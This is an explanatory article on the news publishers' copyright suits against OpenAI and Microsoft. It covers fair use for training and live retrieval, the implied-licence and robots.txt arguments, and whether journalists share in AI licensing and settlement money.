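The US government sided with OpenAI on training in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) on 1 September, three days before the motions. The statement does not make the government a party, and Stein doesn't have to follow it.

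The department argues that a court must judge each use separately. It says training copies an article but shows nothing to the public, so it can't replace the article. If ChatGPT later reproduces a passage, that is a different use, and the department accepts that it may not be transformative.

On this basis the department calls the reasoning in *Kadrey* "deeply flawed" because Chhabria treated training and later outputs as one continuous use. It gives the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. The department says that under the market dilution theory, Didion would have owed Hemingway money each time she published something. The example shows why the theory is odd, but it leaves out the difference in scale that worried Chhabria, since a model can produce far more text than Didion could.

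On competition, the department also argues that if AI companies had to pay for training, only the largest might be able to afford it, and most of the money would go to established media companies with big archives. OpenAI's licences so far fit that pattern. But if AI companies don't have to pay, The Seattle Times and Newsday may get nothing instead of a small share. The department says publishers could still sell access to live and paywalled articles.

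The news plaintiffs told Stein to give the statement "no weight at all". They pointed out that the government had written it before either side filed its evidence, PayAuthors reported. They also said it ignored the Copyright Office's analysis and departed from a March 2026 White House policy that encourages licensing.

Their point about the evidence is good, especially on market harm, where the facts matter most. Their other two points are less convincing. The department does mention the Copyright Office report, dismissing its reasoning as "threadbare" in a footnote. In its policy, the White House asked Congress to consider ways to make licensing easier, but according to the department, the White House also took the position that training on copyrighted material does not break copyright law.

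### Outside briefs and the wait for a ruling

On 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from people and organisations outside the case, Hendrix reported. The publishers' supporters include the News/Media Alliance, America's Newspapers, ProPublica, the recording industry, Hollywood unions and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. Library associations, Public Knowledge, technology trade groups and the investment firm Khosla Ventures support OpenAI and Microsoft.

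OpenAI published extracts from 20 supportive filings on 30 October. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, noted that the company mentioned no brief on the publishers' side. OpenAI quoted Sag, who formally supports neither party, but left out the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia. The foundation told Stein that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

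Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade group that also filed a brief, has accused the technology industry of presenting its lobbying as national security policy. Stein is more likely to be interested in what the outside groups can add on disputed points, such as whether licensing is practical.

OpenAI has requested oral argument, but by early December there was no public sign of a date for it or of a ruling. Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reported on 24 November that summary judgment briefing was complete in the book authors' parallel case and that the court would schedule a hearing. Stein could hear the news and book cases together. He could also wait for the publishers' last papers on retrieval, due on 18 December, before ruling on training.

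## The dispute over chatbots that fetch live articles

Copying articles to answer users' questions, known as retrieval, raises a separate fair use question from copying them for training. In its motion of 4 September 2026, OpenAI asks Judge Stein to approve both kinds of copying. He could rule for OpenAI on training and against it on retrieval. The Seattle Times and Newsday's retrieval claim covers the reporting they are selling today, while much of their training claim covers old articles.

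### What ChatGPT copies when it searches the web

OpenAI added web browsing to ChatGPT in early 2023. In its brief, OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks when MoMA, the New York art museum, opens today. The steps below follow that request, with some details from PPC Land's report on the brief.

| Step | What happens | Text copied | Who copies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question | Microsoft's crawler, bingbot, visits websites and builds the Bing index | Web pages | Microsoft |
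| 1. Search query | ChatGPT rewrites the question as "MoMA NYC opening hours July 23, 2026" and sends it to Bing | None | Nobody |
| 2. Search results | Bing returns links with short snippets | A snippet from each page | Microsoft sends it and OpenAI receives it |
| 3. Choice of pages | ChatGPT decides which results look relevant | Nothing new | Nobody |
| 4. Page request | OpenAI's agent, ChatGPT-User, asks the website for the page | The page's content | OpenAI |
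| 5. Excerpt | Browse picks out the relevant passages for the model | A limited excerpt | OpenAI |
| 6. Answer | The model combines facts from several pages and adds links | Any wording it repeats | OpenAI |

OpenAI refers only to "alleged" copies, but storing someone's text on a computer can count as copying it even if nobody reads the copy. Users see only the final answer, and OpenAI says the model also limits how many words from any one source can appear in it.

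OpenAI says that for more than 96 per cent of the copies the publishers complain about, it received a snippet from Bing and never requested the page from the publisher's website. If that is right, most of the alleged copying resembles an ordinary search result.

OpenAI gives a figure of 4 per cent without a total, so the number of copies it represents is unclear. The figure also covers only the five news plaintiffs' articles, and it may not describe how ChatGPT works now. In 2024 OpenAI introduced another crawler, OAI-SearchBot, for ChatGPT's search features. If ChatGPT answers from pages that OpenAI has already stored, it does not need to contact the newspaper's website when the user asks. The Seattle Times and Newsday believe that OpenAI keeps such an index, but they have no public proof.

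### Taking facts or replacing the article

OpenAI argues that Browse reads articles to find facts, which nobody owns, and then writes something new. OpenAI relies on *Assessment Technologies v. WIREdata* (2003), in which a company wanted property data that Wisconsin tax assessors had stored in copyrighted software. A federal appeals court in Chicago said that copying the software would be fair use if there were no other way to get the data out.

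The comparison with *WIREdata* works well for museum opening hours but less well for a newspaper investigation, because the software company in that case had not collected the data. A newspaper pays to gather the facts and write them up, then sells the article that OpenAI copies. The newspaper still doesn't own the facts, but this makes the copying harder to excuse.

OpenAI says the Google Books decision settles the question of market harm, because a reader who wanted only a fact has taken nothing that copyright protects. Its brief includes a real conversation from 26 September 2024 in which a user asked when Hurricane Helene would make landfall. Someone who gets that answer from ChatGPT may not open a newspaper's story about the storm, but the newspaper has no copyright in the forecast.

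The publishers reply that retrieval has the same purpose as the article, which is to deliver news to readers, according to PayAuthors. Google's snippets were fragments that helped people find a book, whereas ChatGPT's answer is a finished account that may leave the user with no further use for the source. The New York Times' *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026) objects to this use of Bing's index and to answers that closely summarise the newspaper's articles.

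Two Second Circuit decisions, which bind Stein, help the publishers. In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), the court ruled against a service that recorded television news and let clients search it and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The search function was useful, but the clips gave clients too much of what Fox sold. *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999) concerned a company that sold English abstracts of Japanese business news. The court found that most of the abstracts infringed because they followed the original articles too closely, and it rejected the fair use defence. OpenAI nevertheless cites the case for the principle that anyone may restate facts.

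The result may therefore depend on how closely ChatGPT's answers follow an article's wording and structure. Stein has ruled that one set of bullet-point summaries did not infringe. But in November 2025 another Manhattan judge, Colleen McMahon, let Newsday and other publishers proceed with a similar claim against Cohere. They claimed that Cohere's summaries copied their expression, and McMahon did not decide at that stage whether this was true.

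Even if an answer contains only facts, OpenAI has to justify copying the page to produce it. The publishers can argue that OpenAI should have paid for that copy, and they have better evidence of a licensing market for fetching live articles than for training. Many of OpenAI's deals cover the display of current journalism, and Newsday can also point to ProRata as a buyer for its articles.

The evidence of lost visits is less clear. The publishers quote the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, who said that by June 2025 OpenAI was scraping 1,500 pages for every visitor it sent to a website, compared with 18 for Google. The comparison shows how little traffic OpenAI returns, but OpenAI's figure may include pages collected for training. A ratio for ChatGPT-User alone would be better evidence of the visits publishers lose to retrieval.

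### The Wikimedia Foundation's middle position

The Wikimedia Foundation proposed judging the two uses separately, saying that training is probably fair use but that fetching and reproducing web pages probably is not. On 29 October it asked Stein for permission to file its brief, which supports neither side. Stein accepted outside briefs a week later, Hendrix reported, and the foundation's was probably among them.

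Rijo (2026) writes in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* that the foundation's approach would require chatbots that fetch pages to obey the pages' licences. Wikipedia lets anyone reuse its articles, even commercially, on conditions that include crediting the source. A company relying on fair use could ignore those conditions. Wikimedia therefore has an interest in the outcome even though, unlike the newspapers, it doesn't charge readers.

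Folha de S.Paulo's *Wikipédia defende meio-termo em disputa judicial entre New York Times e OpenAI* (2026) says the foundation's position is that permission should be required when a chatbot reproduces protected material for a user. As described, this position does not cover cases where a chatbot fetches a whole article but takes only the facts, which OpenAI says is what Browse normally does.

The Wikimedia Foundation worries that an extreme ruling in either direction could threaten the open web, according to Bonk (2026) in *The Wikimedia Foundation weighs in on the NYT's case against OpenAI*. The foundation's brief is useful to the publishers because it comes from an organisation that disagrees with them about training. The Department of Justice also supports OpenAI on training, but it wants courts to judge each use separately, which would allow them to rule differently on retrieval.

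### The claims over Copilot

In their September motion, the publishers asked for judgment on retrieval and chatbot answers against Microsoft only. They said the same claims against OpenAI should wait for a ruling on their sanctions motion. Stein has since set a separate timetable for retrieval.

Microsoft's Copilot gets its information from Bing's index, so Microsoft can be responsible for every copy from the first crawl to the final answer. The publishers have evidence from Microsoft's records that people clicked through to news sites less often from Copilot than from ordinary Bing searches. The records cover the websites of The New York Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis, but the figures are redacted in the court file.

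A lower click-through rate is good evidence that an answer can replace a visit, but it doesn't show why. If Copilot gave readers the facts in its own words, Microsoft can argue, as OpenAI does, that copyright does not protect against the loss of those visits.

In Microsoft's figures, 59,545 of 8.2 million Copilot conversations shared at least 16 words with the plaintiffs' news content, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*. Microsoft says the conversations rarely reproduced substantial portions of a work.

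That is about one conversation in 138, a far higher rate than the 24 matches OpenAI's expert found in 20 million ChatGPT conversations. The two counts may come from different tests, so they don't prove that Copilot copies more. A 16-word match could be a politician's quote that dozens of websites carried. But the publishers could use the longer matches as examples, and the Copilot figure suggests they have thousands of conversations to examine.

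MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims* (2026) reports Microsoft's reply that the publishers had "every ability to opt out of web grounding" and had no evidence of market substitution. Microsoft added that the publishers evidently prefer traditional search engines because they have built a business around them. The publishers would probably not dispute this, since they tolerate search engines copying their pages in return for the readers that search sends them.

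Microsoft's argument about opting out is stronger for later copies than for early ones. Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing in February 2023 but did not announce until September that websites could use page tags to limit the chatbot's use of their content while staying in Bing search. Before then, a newspaper that wanted to avoid the chatbot risked losing search traffic.

The publishers have also accused Microsoft of selling Bing's index to OpenAI and secretly crawling websites on OpenAI's behalf. PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026) summarises a 16 October version of their motion that makes this allegation. The Seattle Times and Newsday had made much the same claim without citing any document. The allegation affects the retrieval claim only if OpenAI used that copy of the index to answer questions, not just for training. In that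 case, OpenAI held far more text than the snippets it describes.

### Did publishers consent by not blocking OpenAI?

OpenAI has a second defence in case Stein decides that retrieval is not fair use. It says the publishers gave it an implied licence, meaning permission that a court infers from someone's conduct.

In March 2023 OpenAI announced its browsing agent, ChatGPT-User, and said that the agent would obey robots.txt, so a publisher could have kept it out by adding two lines to that file. OpenAI also published the agent's internet addresses so that websites could refuse its requests outright, which OpenAI calls a hard block. OpenAI argues that publishers who knew this and didn't block the agent had agreed to its visits until they changed their minds.

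New York Times staff discussed the announcement on 1 April 2023, nine days after OpenAI made it. The newspaper did not block the agent for nearly a year and added a hard block in April 2024. The Intercept blocked the agent in January 2024. The dates for the other news plaintiffs are redacted.

OpenAI's main precedent is *Field v. Google* (2006). Blake Field, a lawyer, put his writing on a website and sued Google for showing stored copies of the pages. Field knew that a simple tag would have stopped Google but chose not to use it. A federal court in Nevada found that he had given Google an implied licence.

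The publishers say that copyright is not an "opt out" system and that they objected through their terms of use, their crawler blocks and their lawsuits. *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a decision from Stein's court, supports their position. Meltwater searched news sites for its clients and sent them headlines and extracts. Judge Denise Cote rejected its fair use defence, noting that clients clicked through to the full stories only about 0.08 per cent of the time. She also refused to treat the absence of a robots.txt block as permission, partly because the file did not specify which uses the owner allowed.

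OpenAI answers that Meltwater offered no expert evidence about robots.txt. It says a publisher can now make the distinction Cote wanted by letting in one of OpenAI's crawlers and blocking another. That reasonably distinguishes the case from *Meltwater*, but it does not mean that a publisher's silence is consent. The New York Times was negotiating with OpenAI for payment during much of 2023, so it is hard to infer that the paper meant to let OpenAI copy its articles for free.

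The defence is also weak for the snippets, because they came from Bing's index, and blocking ChatGPT-User would not have removed a newspaper from that index. If more than 96 per cent of the alleged copies were snippets, OpenAI needs fair use, or some permission given to Microsoft, to defend nearly all the alleged copying.

Publishers also cannot be sure that robots.txt still blocks OpenAI's browsing agent, ChatGPT-User. In December 2025, OpenAI changed its guidance to warn that robots.txt rules may not apply to the agent because a person has requested the visit. Since that change, a publisher's failure to list the agent in robots.txt is weaker evidence of consent.

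### Newsday's and The Seattle Times' paywalls and crawler rules

The two newspapers had different restrictions in place when OpenAI introduced browsing.

| | Newsday | The Seattle Times |
|---|---|---|
| Paywall in early 2023 | Closed to non-subscribers since August 2022 | Metered since 2013, with some free page views |
| Terms of service | Since 12 October 2023, no AI training and no automated collection | In the version dated 9 July 2026, no AI training or grounding and no unauthorised automated retrieval |
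| Robots.txt | Blocks OpenAI and Common Crawl, from an unknown date | Not described in the complaint |

Newsday has a better answer to the implied licence defence than The Seattle Times. It closed its own articles to non-subscribers months before OpenAI announced ChatGPT-User, and a publisher that charges every reader has not obviously invited a software company to read for free. The Seattle Times' metered paywall is easier to get past, because websites use small files called cookies to recognise returning visitors, and a crawler that doesn't store them could look like a new reader on every page.

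The Seattle Times' terms are clearer about retrieval because they explicitly forbid "grounding." They also forbid using its articles to create a substitute for a subscription. But the newspapers have not said when that wording first appeared, and a version from July 2026 doesn't establish whether there was consent in 2023. Newsday's AI clause mentions training and software development. Its separate ban on automated collection of articles applies more directly to a crawler that fetches them for an answer.

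The newspapers also need to show which of OpenAI's crawlers they blocked:

- Blocking GPTBot, the training crawler, shows that a publisher objects to training, but does not stop ChatGPT from fetching an article for a user.
- A publisher might allow OAI-SearchBot, the search crawler, in the hope of getting links and readers.
- OpenAI's argument about consent since March 2023 concerns ChatGPT-User, the browsing agent.

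Many publishers treat the crawlers differently. FT Strategies' *Robots.txt as strategic intent* found that 39 of 70 publishers fully blocked GPTBot, but only 16 fully blocked OAI-SearchBot. According to Search Engine Journal, a site that blocks retrieval may lose its place among a chatbot's sources, which gives publishers a reason to let the search crawler in. A publisher that did so would find it harder to deny that it had allowed some retrieval.

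The newspapers say that Newsday blocks "OpenAI" but don't name the crawler. They cite the journalist Ben Welsh's survey, *Who blocks OpenAI, Google AI and Common Crawl?*, which appears to track GPTBot, the crawler that collects training data. The survey may therefore show only that Newsday refused to let OpenAI train on its articles, not that it blocked ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages live. The newspapers also say that OpenAI first supported robots.txt in August 2023, which fits GPTBot, not ChatGPT-User.

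Old versions of the papers' robots.txt files could settle the matter. Welsh's system collects each site's file twice a day, and web archives keep copies too. If either paper blocked ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's browsing agent, soon after March 2023, OpenAI could claim that paper's consent for almost no period. If Newsday blocked only GPTBot, OpenAI could say that the paper knew how to refuse a crawler and didn't refuse the browsing agent. If The Seattle Times' file allowed ChatGPT-User, OpenAI could cite the file against the paper's terms, which tell visitors to follow robots.txt.

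The newspapers' server records could show what OpenAI received. Some websites send the whole article to any visitor and then hide it behind a subscription notice. If Newsday's did so, OpenAI could have copied the full text without bypassing any access restriction. If the server sent only a headline and a sentence or two, Newsday would have little to sue over in the fetching itself. Proof that OpenAI got around a login would badly damage its claim of consent.

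PPC Land reported that the other publishers' motion lists tools made by outside developers on OpenAI's platform, including Bypass Paywall and Remove Paywall. Another, Article Reader, offers to summarise paywalled articles when given their web addresses. The Seattle Times and Newsday have not cited any of these tools or shown that any of them worked on their sites.

What the two newspapers allowed Microsoft to do also matters. Publishers sometimes let search crawlers read subscriber-only articles so that the stories appear in search results. If The Seattle Times or Newsday gave bingbot that access, the court would have to decide whether the permission extended to Copilot's answers. Microsoft's argument about opting out would be much weaker if the newspapers blocked bingbot or used the company's page tags.

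Finally, the two papers need examples of answers that ChatGPT or Copilot based on articles fetched live from their sites. Answers that closely copied an article's wording would support an infringement claim even if OpenAI had permission to visit the page, because permission to read an article does not necessarily include permission to republish it. If the answers only briefly stated the facts, the newspapers would have to rely on the copies that users never saw.

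Any implied licence probably ended when the newspapers sued on 4 September 2026, so OpenAI will probably have to rely on fair use for articles it has fetched since then. In *Parker v. Yahoo* (2008), another case that OpenAI cites, a federal court in Pennsylvania accepted that a website owner's lawsuit could withdraw his permission.

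## Whether journalists share in the money

If The Seattle Times and Newsday win damages or sell OpenAI a licence, the money will go to the publishers, and copyright law doesn't require them to share it with the reporters who wrote the articles. Ben Werdmuller is a software developer who has led technology teams at nonprofit newsrooms. When the papers sued, he asked on his website, werd.io, whether publishers that accuse AI companies of theft are giving journalists a fair deal themselves (*Two more newsrooms are suing OpenAI. It's complicated*, 2026).

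### Werdmuller's argument

Werdmuller reasons in four steps:

1. AI companies take work from people with few resources and use it to improve models that some of the world's richest companies control.
2. Expanding copyright is a risky remedy, because large owners such as Disney would get most of the benefit and could use it to restrict what other people publish.
3. Lawsuits and licences pay publishers, while journalists benefit only indirectly, if the money keeps their employer in business.
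4. Creators therefore need better contracts, a way to set and enforce terms for their own work online, and new laws.

Werdmuller calls what happened a "giant transfer of property" from people with little power. The difference in power is real, but most staff journalists' work always belonged to their employers. A reporter's own loss is less direct. If chatbots draw readers away from a newspaper, the reporter may lose a raise or a job.

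Werdmuller wants people to stay free to analyse creative work, as search engines do, and he regards training as statistical analysis. But he considers verbatim output plagiarism and training on illegally obtained material theft. He also says models produce text through probability, not intentional reproduction. That matters less in court than he implies, because a company can infringe copyright without meaning to, and intent mainly affects the damages.

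His worry about expanding copyright comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection to the market dilution theory. That worry is a good reason to be careful with the theory, but The Seattle Times and Newsday could win without it. Existing copyright law is enough if ChatGPT repeats their sentences or if OpenAI needed permission to copy their live articles, and a win on either ground would give Disney no new power.

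His argument about who gets paid is stronger, since the largest known news licence went to News Corp. But weaker copyright would not fix that, because it would leave less money to share.

### Who owns a newspaper article

An article that a staff journalist writes as part of the job is a work made for hire. US law treats the newspaper as its author and first owner, so the journalist has no copyright to license or sue over. The reporters who investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for The Seattle Times, for example, have no claim of their own against OpenAI for copying their stories. They could share in any damages only if the newspaper chose to pay them or a contract required it.

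Unlike a staff journalist, a freelance writer owns the copyright in an article unless the writer signs it away or agrees in writing that it is a work made for hire. Without such an agreement, the newspaper gets only the right to publish the article in one issue, in a revision of that issue or in a later issue of the same paper.

Newsday lost the leading case about that limited right. Six freelancers, including Jonathan Tasini, sued Newsday, The New York Times and the publisher of Sports Illustrated over 21 articles from the early 1990s. The publishers had supplied the articles to electronic databases such as LexisNexis, where users could find and open each one separately. The publishers argued that a database was a revision of the print edition. In *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), the Supreme Court rejected that argument 7–2 because database users saw the articles outside their original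 editions, so the publishers had needed the writers' permission.

Newsday's position then partly resembled OpenAI's now. Newsday had put writers' work into a new digital product without paying them again, and it argued that the law already allowed this. But its defence relied on the publishers' limited right, not on fair use.

Freelancers gained less from the *Tasini* ruling than seemed likely at first. Publishers removed many older articles from the databases and increasingly required new contributors to sign over electronic rights. A related class action settled for up to $18 million, but writers were not paid until 2018.

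The same rules now decide who can claim damages for freelance articles. Newsday can sue OpenAI and keep the damages for an article only if the freelancer signed over the copyright. Otherwise the writer could sue, but would first have to register the copyright and would probably be too late to get statutory damages. For articles written before 1978, older law generally presumes that whoever commissioned an article owns the copyright, which favours The Seattle Times on the oldest material in its claim.

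### Where damages from this suit would go

Any damages, minus lawyers' fees, would go to The Seattle Times Company and Newsday LLC. Neither company has publicly said how it would use the money. Alan Fisco did not mention a share for journalists in his message to Seattle Times staff, which Claims Journal carried, nor did Newsday in its statement to D'Auria. Reports on the suit do not mention any position on the proceeds by either paper's newsroom union.

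The Seattle Times Union is negotiating a contract for 170 newsroom employees and for staff in marketing, circulation and operations, according to *Seattle Times* (2026), an article on the labour news site The STAND. In May the union said that management, in a private meeting, had rejected its proposals to prevent AI layoffs and had argued that "journalism doesn't mean journalists".

On 30 September, less than four weeks after The Seattle Times sued OpenAI, about 60 people picketed near the newspaper's office. Kaste (2026) reported in *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI* that management had by then agreed that AI would not interview sources or write stories. The union said this left copy editors, photographers and others unprotected. It also said the company's latest offer would raise most workers' pay by less than 2 per cent, or $48 a paycheck before tax, when inflation was 4.4 per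 cent (Seattle Gay News, *Seattle Times employees picket for AI protections and fair wages*, 2026).

Sharing licence income could make a difference to journalists' pay. If OpenAI paid The Seattle Times $1 million to $5 million a year, the range it was reportedly offering news organisations in 2024, and the paper gave a quarter of that to the 170 newsroom employees, each would get about $1,500 to $7,400 a year. The raise the union complained about comes to roughly $1,250 a year if the company pays its staff every two weeks.

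### The publishers' case for keeping it

Publishers can argue that they take the risks. They cover salaries, editing, travel and libel lawyers before an article earns anything, and they still pay when an investigation produces no article. They also take the risk of going to court. The New York Times, for example, is paying for its own AI cases, and its reporters won't have to contribute if it loses.

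Publishers can also say that the money reaches journalists through jobs. Marc Lacey, a managing editor at The New York Times, made this argument when the NewsGuild, the main union for American newspaper journalists, asked why the company would not share its AI income. According to the NewsGuild's *Inside AI negotiations at The New York Times*, he replied that Times journalists are among the best paid in the industry and that licensing has long helped fund the newsroom, which has added hundreds of roles in recent years.

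The jobs argument is stronger than Werdmuller's phrase "trickle-down benefit" suggests. If a reporter costs The Seattle Times $100,000 a year, including benefits, a licence worth $1 million to $5 million would pay for 10 to 50 reporters. Some union members might reasonably prefer extra colleagues to a bonus.

But a newspaper doesn't have to spend the money that way. An owner could use it to repay debt or take a larger profit, and a chain that is cutting its newsrooms could keep cutting. A publisher that intends to spend AI income on journalism could promise in a union contract to spend a fixed share of it on newsroom jobs.

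### The $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement

Werdmuller's main evidence that publishers keep creators' money is Anthropic's settlement with book authors and publishers. He writes that many publishers "took the money for themselves", even when the rights to a book had returned to its author, but as of September 2026 nobody had received any money from the settlement. Publishers had filed claims to it, many of them wrong, and a good number of publishers have since corrected theirs.

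The settlement concerns pirated books that Anthropic downloaded, since the court had already ruled that training on books was fair use. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026, noting that the authors might have lost at trial and received nothing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic settles with authors and publishers for $1.5B in landmark copyright case* (2026). The figures below come from *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) by Writer Beware, a website that warns authors about bad publishing practices. Writer Beware took the calculation from the novelist Courtney Milan.

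| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1.5 billion |
| Lawyers' fees | $101.6 million |
| Expenses, administration and awards to three lead plaintiffs | $20.9 million |
| Left for authors and publishers | $1.378 billion |
| Works claimed, out of 482,460 eligible | 440,490 |
| Payment per work | $3,127 |
| Half of that payment | $1,564 |

Early reports estimated a payment of $3,000 per work, before fees, for about 500,000 works. The actual payment per work is slightly higher, even after fees, because the judge cut the fees the lawyers requested and nobody claimed almost 9 per cent of the works.

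Authors and publishers split the payment equally by default if the book is still under an ordinary publishing contract. An author who self-published the book or had recovered the rights can claim all of it. Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that publishers get a share because a publisher with an exclusive licence is the legal owner of the publishing rights, while the author who receives royalties is the "beneficial" owner. The equal split follows a clause in many book contracts about money from copyright suits.

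Many authors resent that split. Authors brought the suit, and Writer Beware says publishers showed little interest until they learned how large the settlement was. So publishers, unlike the newspapers, can't justify their half by saying they took the legal risk. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles in the settlement and could receive about $21 million if it gets $1,500 for each.

Problems began in early September, when the settlement administrator showed claimants what others had claimed for the same books. According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), authors mainly reported that some publishers had claimed half or all of the payment for books whose rights had returned to the author, and that others had claimed all of it for books still in print. Hershberger (2026), in *Publisher Errors, Agent Claims, and More in the Anthropic Settlement*, also reported claims by literary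 agents and apparent scammers.

Many of these claims look like clerical mistakes. Several publishers told the administrator they had selected 100 per cent by accident. The chief executive of Kensington Publishing blamed a misunderstanding about a form for claiming many books at once, and HarperCollins corrected claims on books it no longer controlled. Several agencies said they had not meant to claim anything. Some authors were still finding the same errors in November because the administrator had to review every correction by hand.

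According to the Authors Guild's *Important Information Regarding Anthropic Copyright Settlement Claim Notices* (2026), a publisher may be entitled to half the payment for a book whose rights have since returned to the author, if it still held those rights when Anthropic's downloads ended on 10 August 2022.

The serious disagreement is over educational books, which have no default split. Many educational publishers want to divide the payment according to the author's royalty rate. An author with a 10 per cent royalty would get about $313 and the publisher about $2,814. Publishers Weekly reported that Sage Publishing emailed authors recommending 10 per cent, then agreed to send a new email after a textbook authors' association called the first one misleading. A *For Dummies* author wrote in a comment on Writer Beware that Wiley was claiming 90 per cent because it considered the series educational,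 although ordinary bookshops sell it.

Book authors, at least, can dispute a payment, and the administrator won't pay out on a disputed book until the parties agree or a court-appointed official decides. An author who filed no claim can still receive a share if the publisher filed one, as the Authors Guild explains, but may lose it if the administrator cannot reach them.

The settlement covers only books with a registered copyright, so authors still depend on their publishers to have registered their books. One author complained that a publisher had failed to register three of her books, so she received nothing for them, and that it would collect half of the payment for the two it did register.

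Staff journalists would be worse off in a similar settlement. They own no copyright in their articles, so they would have no claim to a share of the money.

### Newsrooms that share AI income

Publishers can share licence income even when they don't have to, and some do.

| Publisher | Source of the money | What writers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Le Monde (France) | Licences with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta | 25% of the revenue, shared among staff journalists |
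| Agence France-Presse (France) | Online platforms' payments for its articles | €275 a year for each journalist |
| Other French publishers | AI licences | Several hundred euros a year, or a percentage |
| HarperCollins (United States, books) | An AI licence at $5,000 a book | A split of the fee between author and publisher |
| The New York Times (United States) | A licence with Amazon | No share of the fee for staff journalists |

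Le Monde pays journalists a quarter of the money from its three AI deals as a yearly bonus. Its chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, told Brooker (2026), in *Le Monde CEO urges publishers to sign AI partnerships to stay competitive*, that the deals had brought in significant revenue and that he saw no drawbacks so far. He gave no total, so the size of the bonus is unknown. He wants other publishers to sign deals too, so sharing the money has evidently not put him off.

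The Agence France-Presse arrangement dates from 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and covers payments from companies such as Google. It pays only about €23 a month, but local hires, temporary staff and regular freelancers also get it, according to London Freelance's *French unions at AFP get Google cash for journalists*. The figures for other French publishers come from Briefly's *Some French publishers are giving AI revenue directly to journalists*, a summary of a Nieman Lab report.

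The HarperCollins licence is the closest American example, but it covers books, whose authors usually keep their copyright. Publishers Weekly reported that the buyer was widely believed to be Microsoft.

No American newspaper appears to give its staff a direct share of AI licence income. NewsGuild's president, Jon Schleuss, said in the union's *In France, AI profits go to reporters* that NewsGuild had raised the subject in several negotiations but that companies would not give even basic details of their deals. A percentage is hard to negotiate without knowing how much the deals are worth.

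### What the unions have won

The most important American test is at The New York Times, where the union wants a share of the income from AI training licences. Isaac Aronow, who is on the union's bargaining committee, told the NewsGuild that journalists already get a percentage when the company licenses one of their articles to, for example, a publication in Brazil, but get nothing when it licenses the whole archive to an AI company.

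Management crossed out the proposal and offered language about a discussion committee, which the newsroom already had. Lacey said it was unwise to write AI restrictions into a contract while the technology was changing so quickly. That may be a fair objection to detailed rules about newsroom tools, but a percentage of licence income would work the same way however the technology changed.

The company did agree not to make digital replicas of employees without their permission. Aronow told the *Columbia Journalism Review* that at a session on 27 April it rejected or changed most of the union's other AI proposals, including one requiring human oversight. The contract was still unsettled on 17 September, when staff protested outside the newspaper's 175th anniversary gala (Katz, 2026, *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala*). There was no public sign of an agreement by early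 December.

Unions have had more success protecting jobs. By September 2025 the NewsGuild had AI terms in 43 contracts, including protection against replacement, labels on machine-written text and ethics committees. In May 2026 just over 50 journalists at TIME won strong protections against AI job losses, along with raises of 8.75 to 11 per cent over three years, according to NewsGuild of New York's *NewsGuild of NY–represented journalists at TIME win new contract* (2026).

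Journalists at three smaller papers in Skagit County, north of Seattle, accepted weaker terms in a contract they approved on the day The Seattle Times sued OpenAI. Their employer must tell them when it changes its rules on AI and negotiate over the effects if they ask, but it can still make the changes. One reporter called this a good compromise but not the firm rule he had wanted (Fletcher, 2026, *Skagit News Workers settle for deal*).

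Werdmuller's model for contracts is the Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers. After its 2023 strike, the guild won terms that stop studios from using AI-generated material to reduce a writer's pay or credit. He says a revised 2026 contract also requires studios to give written notice before they train models on writers' work, and lets the union discuss compensation, which does not guarantee payment.

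Studios usually own scripts as works made for hire, just as newspapers own staff articles. Screenwriters still get residuals, which are further payments when a studio reuses their work, because their union negotiated them. Journalists could negotiate similar payments without a change in copyright law. But the Writers Guild bargains with the major studios as a group, while newspaper unions mostly negotiate with one company at a time, and many journalists have no union.

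### Really Simple Licensing

Contracts with an employer do little for independent writers, so Werdmuller also wants a system that lets creators set terms for AI companies directly. His example is Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a technical standard published in December 2025 that adds licence terms to a website's robots.txt file. The site's owner can ask for a subscription, a fee for each crawl or a credit, in terms that crawlers can read automatically.

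More than 50 organisations, including Reddit and BuzzFeed, back RSL, according to the newsletter News Machines. Werdmuller says no major AI company has agreed to comply. Without buyers, the standard only lists prices, and crawlers can ignore it as easily as the rest of robots.txt.

Other licensing services have also had trouble producing income. News Machines cites reports that ProRata, which signed up Newsday in 2025, had more than 700 publishers but had paid them "minimal" amounts by December of that year. TollBit, which charges AI crawlers for access, had over 3,000 publishers but had reportedly earned them nothing by January 2026.

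RSL's supporters hope it can work like ASCAP, the American society that collects fees when broadcasters and venues play its members' songs. ASCAP can demand these fees because playing a song in public without permission usually infringes copyright. AI companies will have a similar reason to pay only if courts decide that they need licences, so RSL depends partly on the outcome of lawsuits like this one.

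ASCAP pays songwriters their half of the royalties directly rather than through a music publisher, but RSL payments would go to whoever controls the website. Werdmuller makes this point about Reddit, whose users would probably get nothing for their posts, and it also applies to a newspaper's staff. An independent journalist with a personal website could in theory benefit.

### The European rules

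European law comes closest to what Werdmuller wants. Article 15 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive gives news publishers the right to decide whether online services such as Google can use their publications, apart from links and very short extracts. Article 15(5) requires member states to ensure that writers get an "appropriate share" of the money publishers receive for such uses. The directive doesn't define that share, and countries have chosen very different rules.

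| Country | Writers' share of the revenue |
|---|---|
| Germany | At least one third |
| Italy | 2 to 5% |
| France | An "appropriate and equitable" share, set mainly by agreements at each company |

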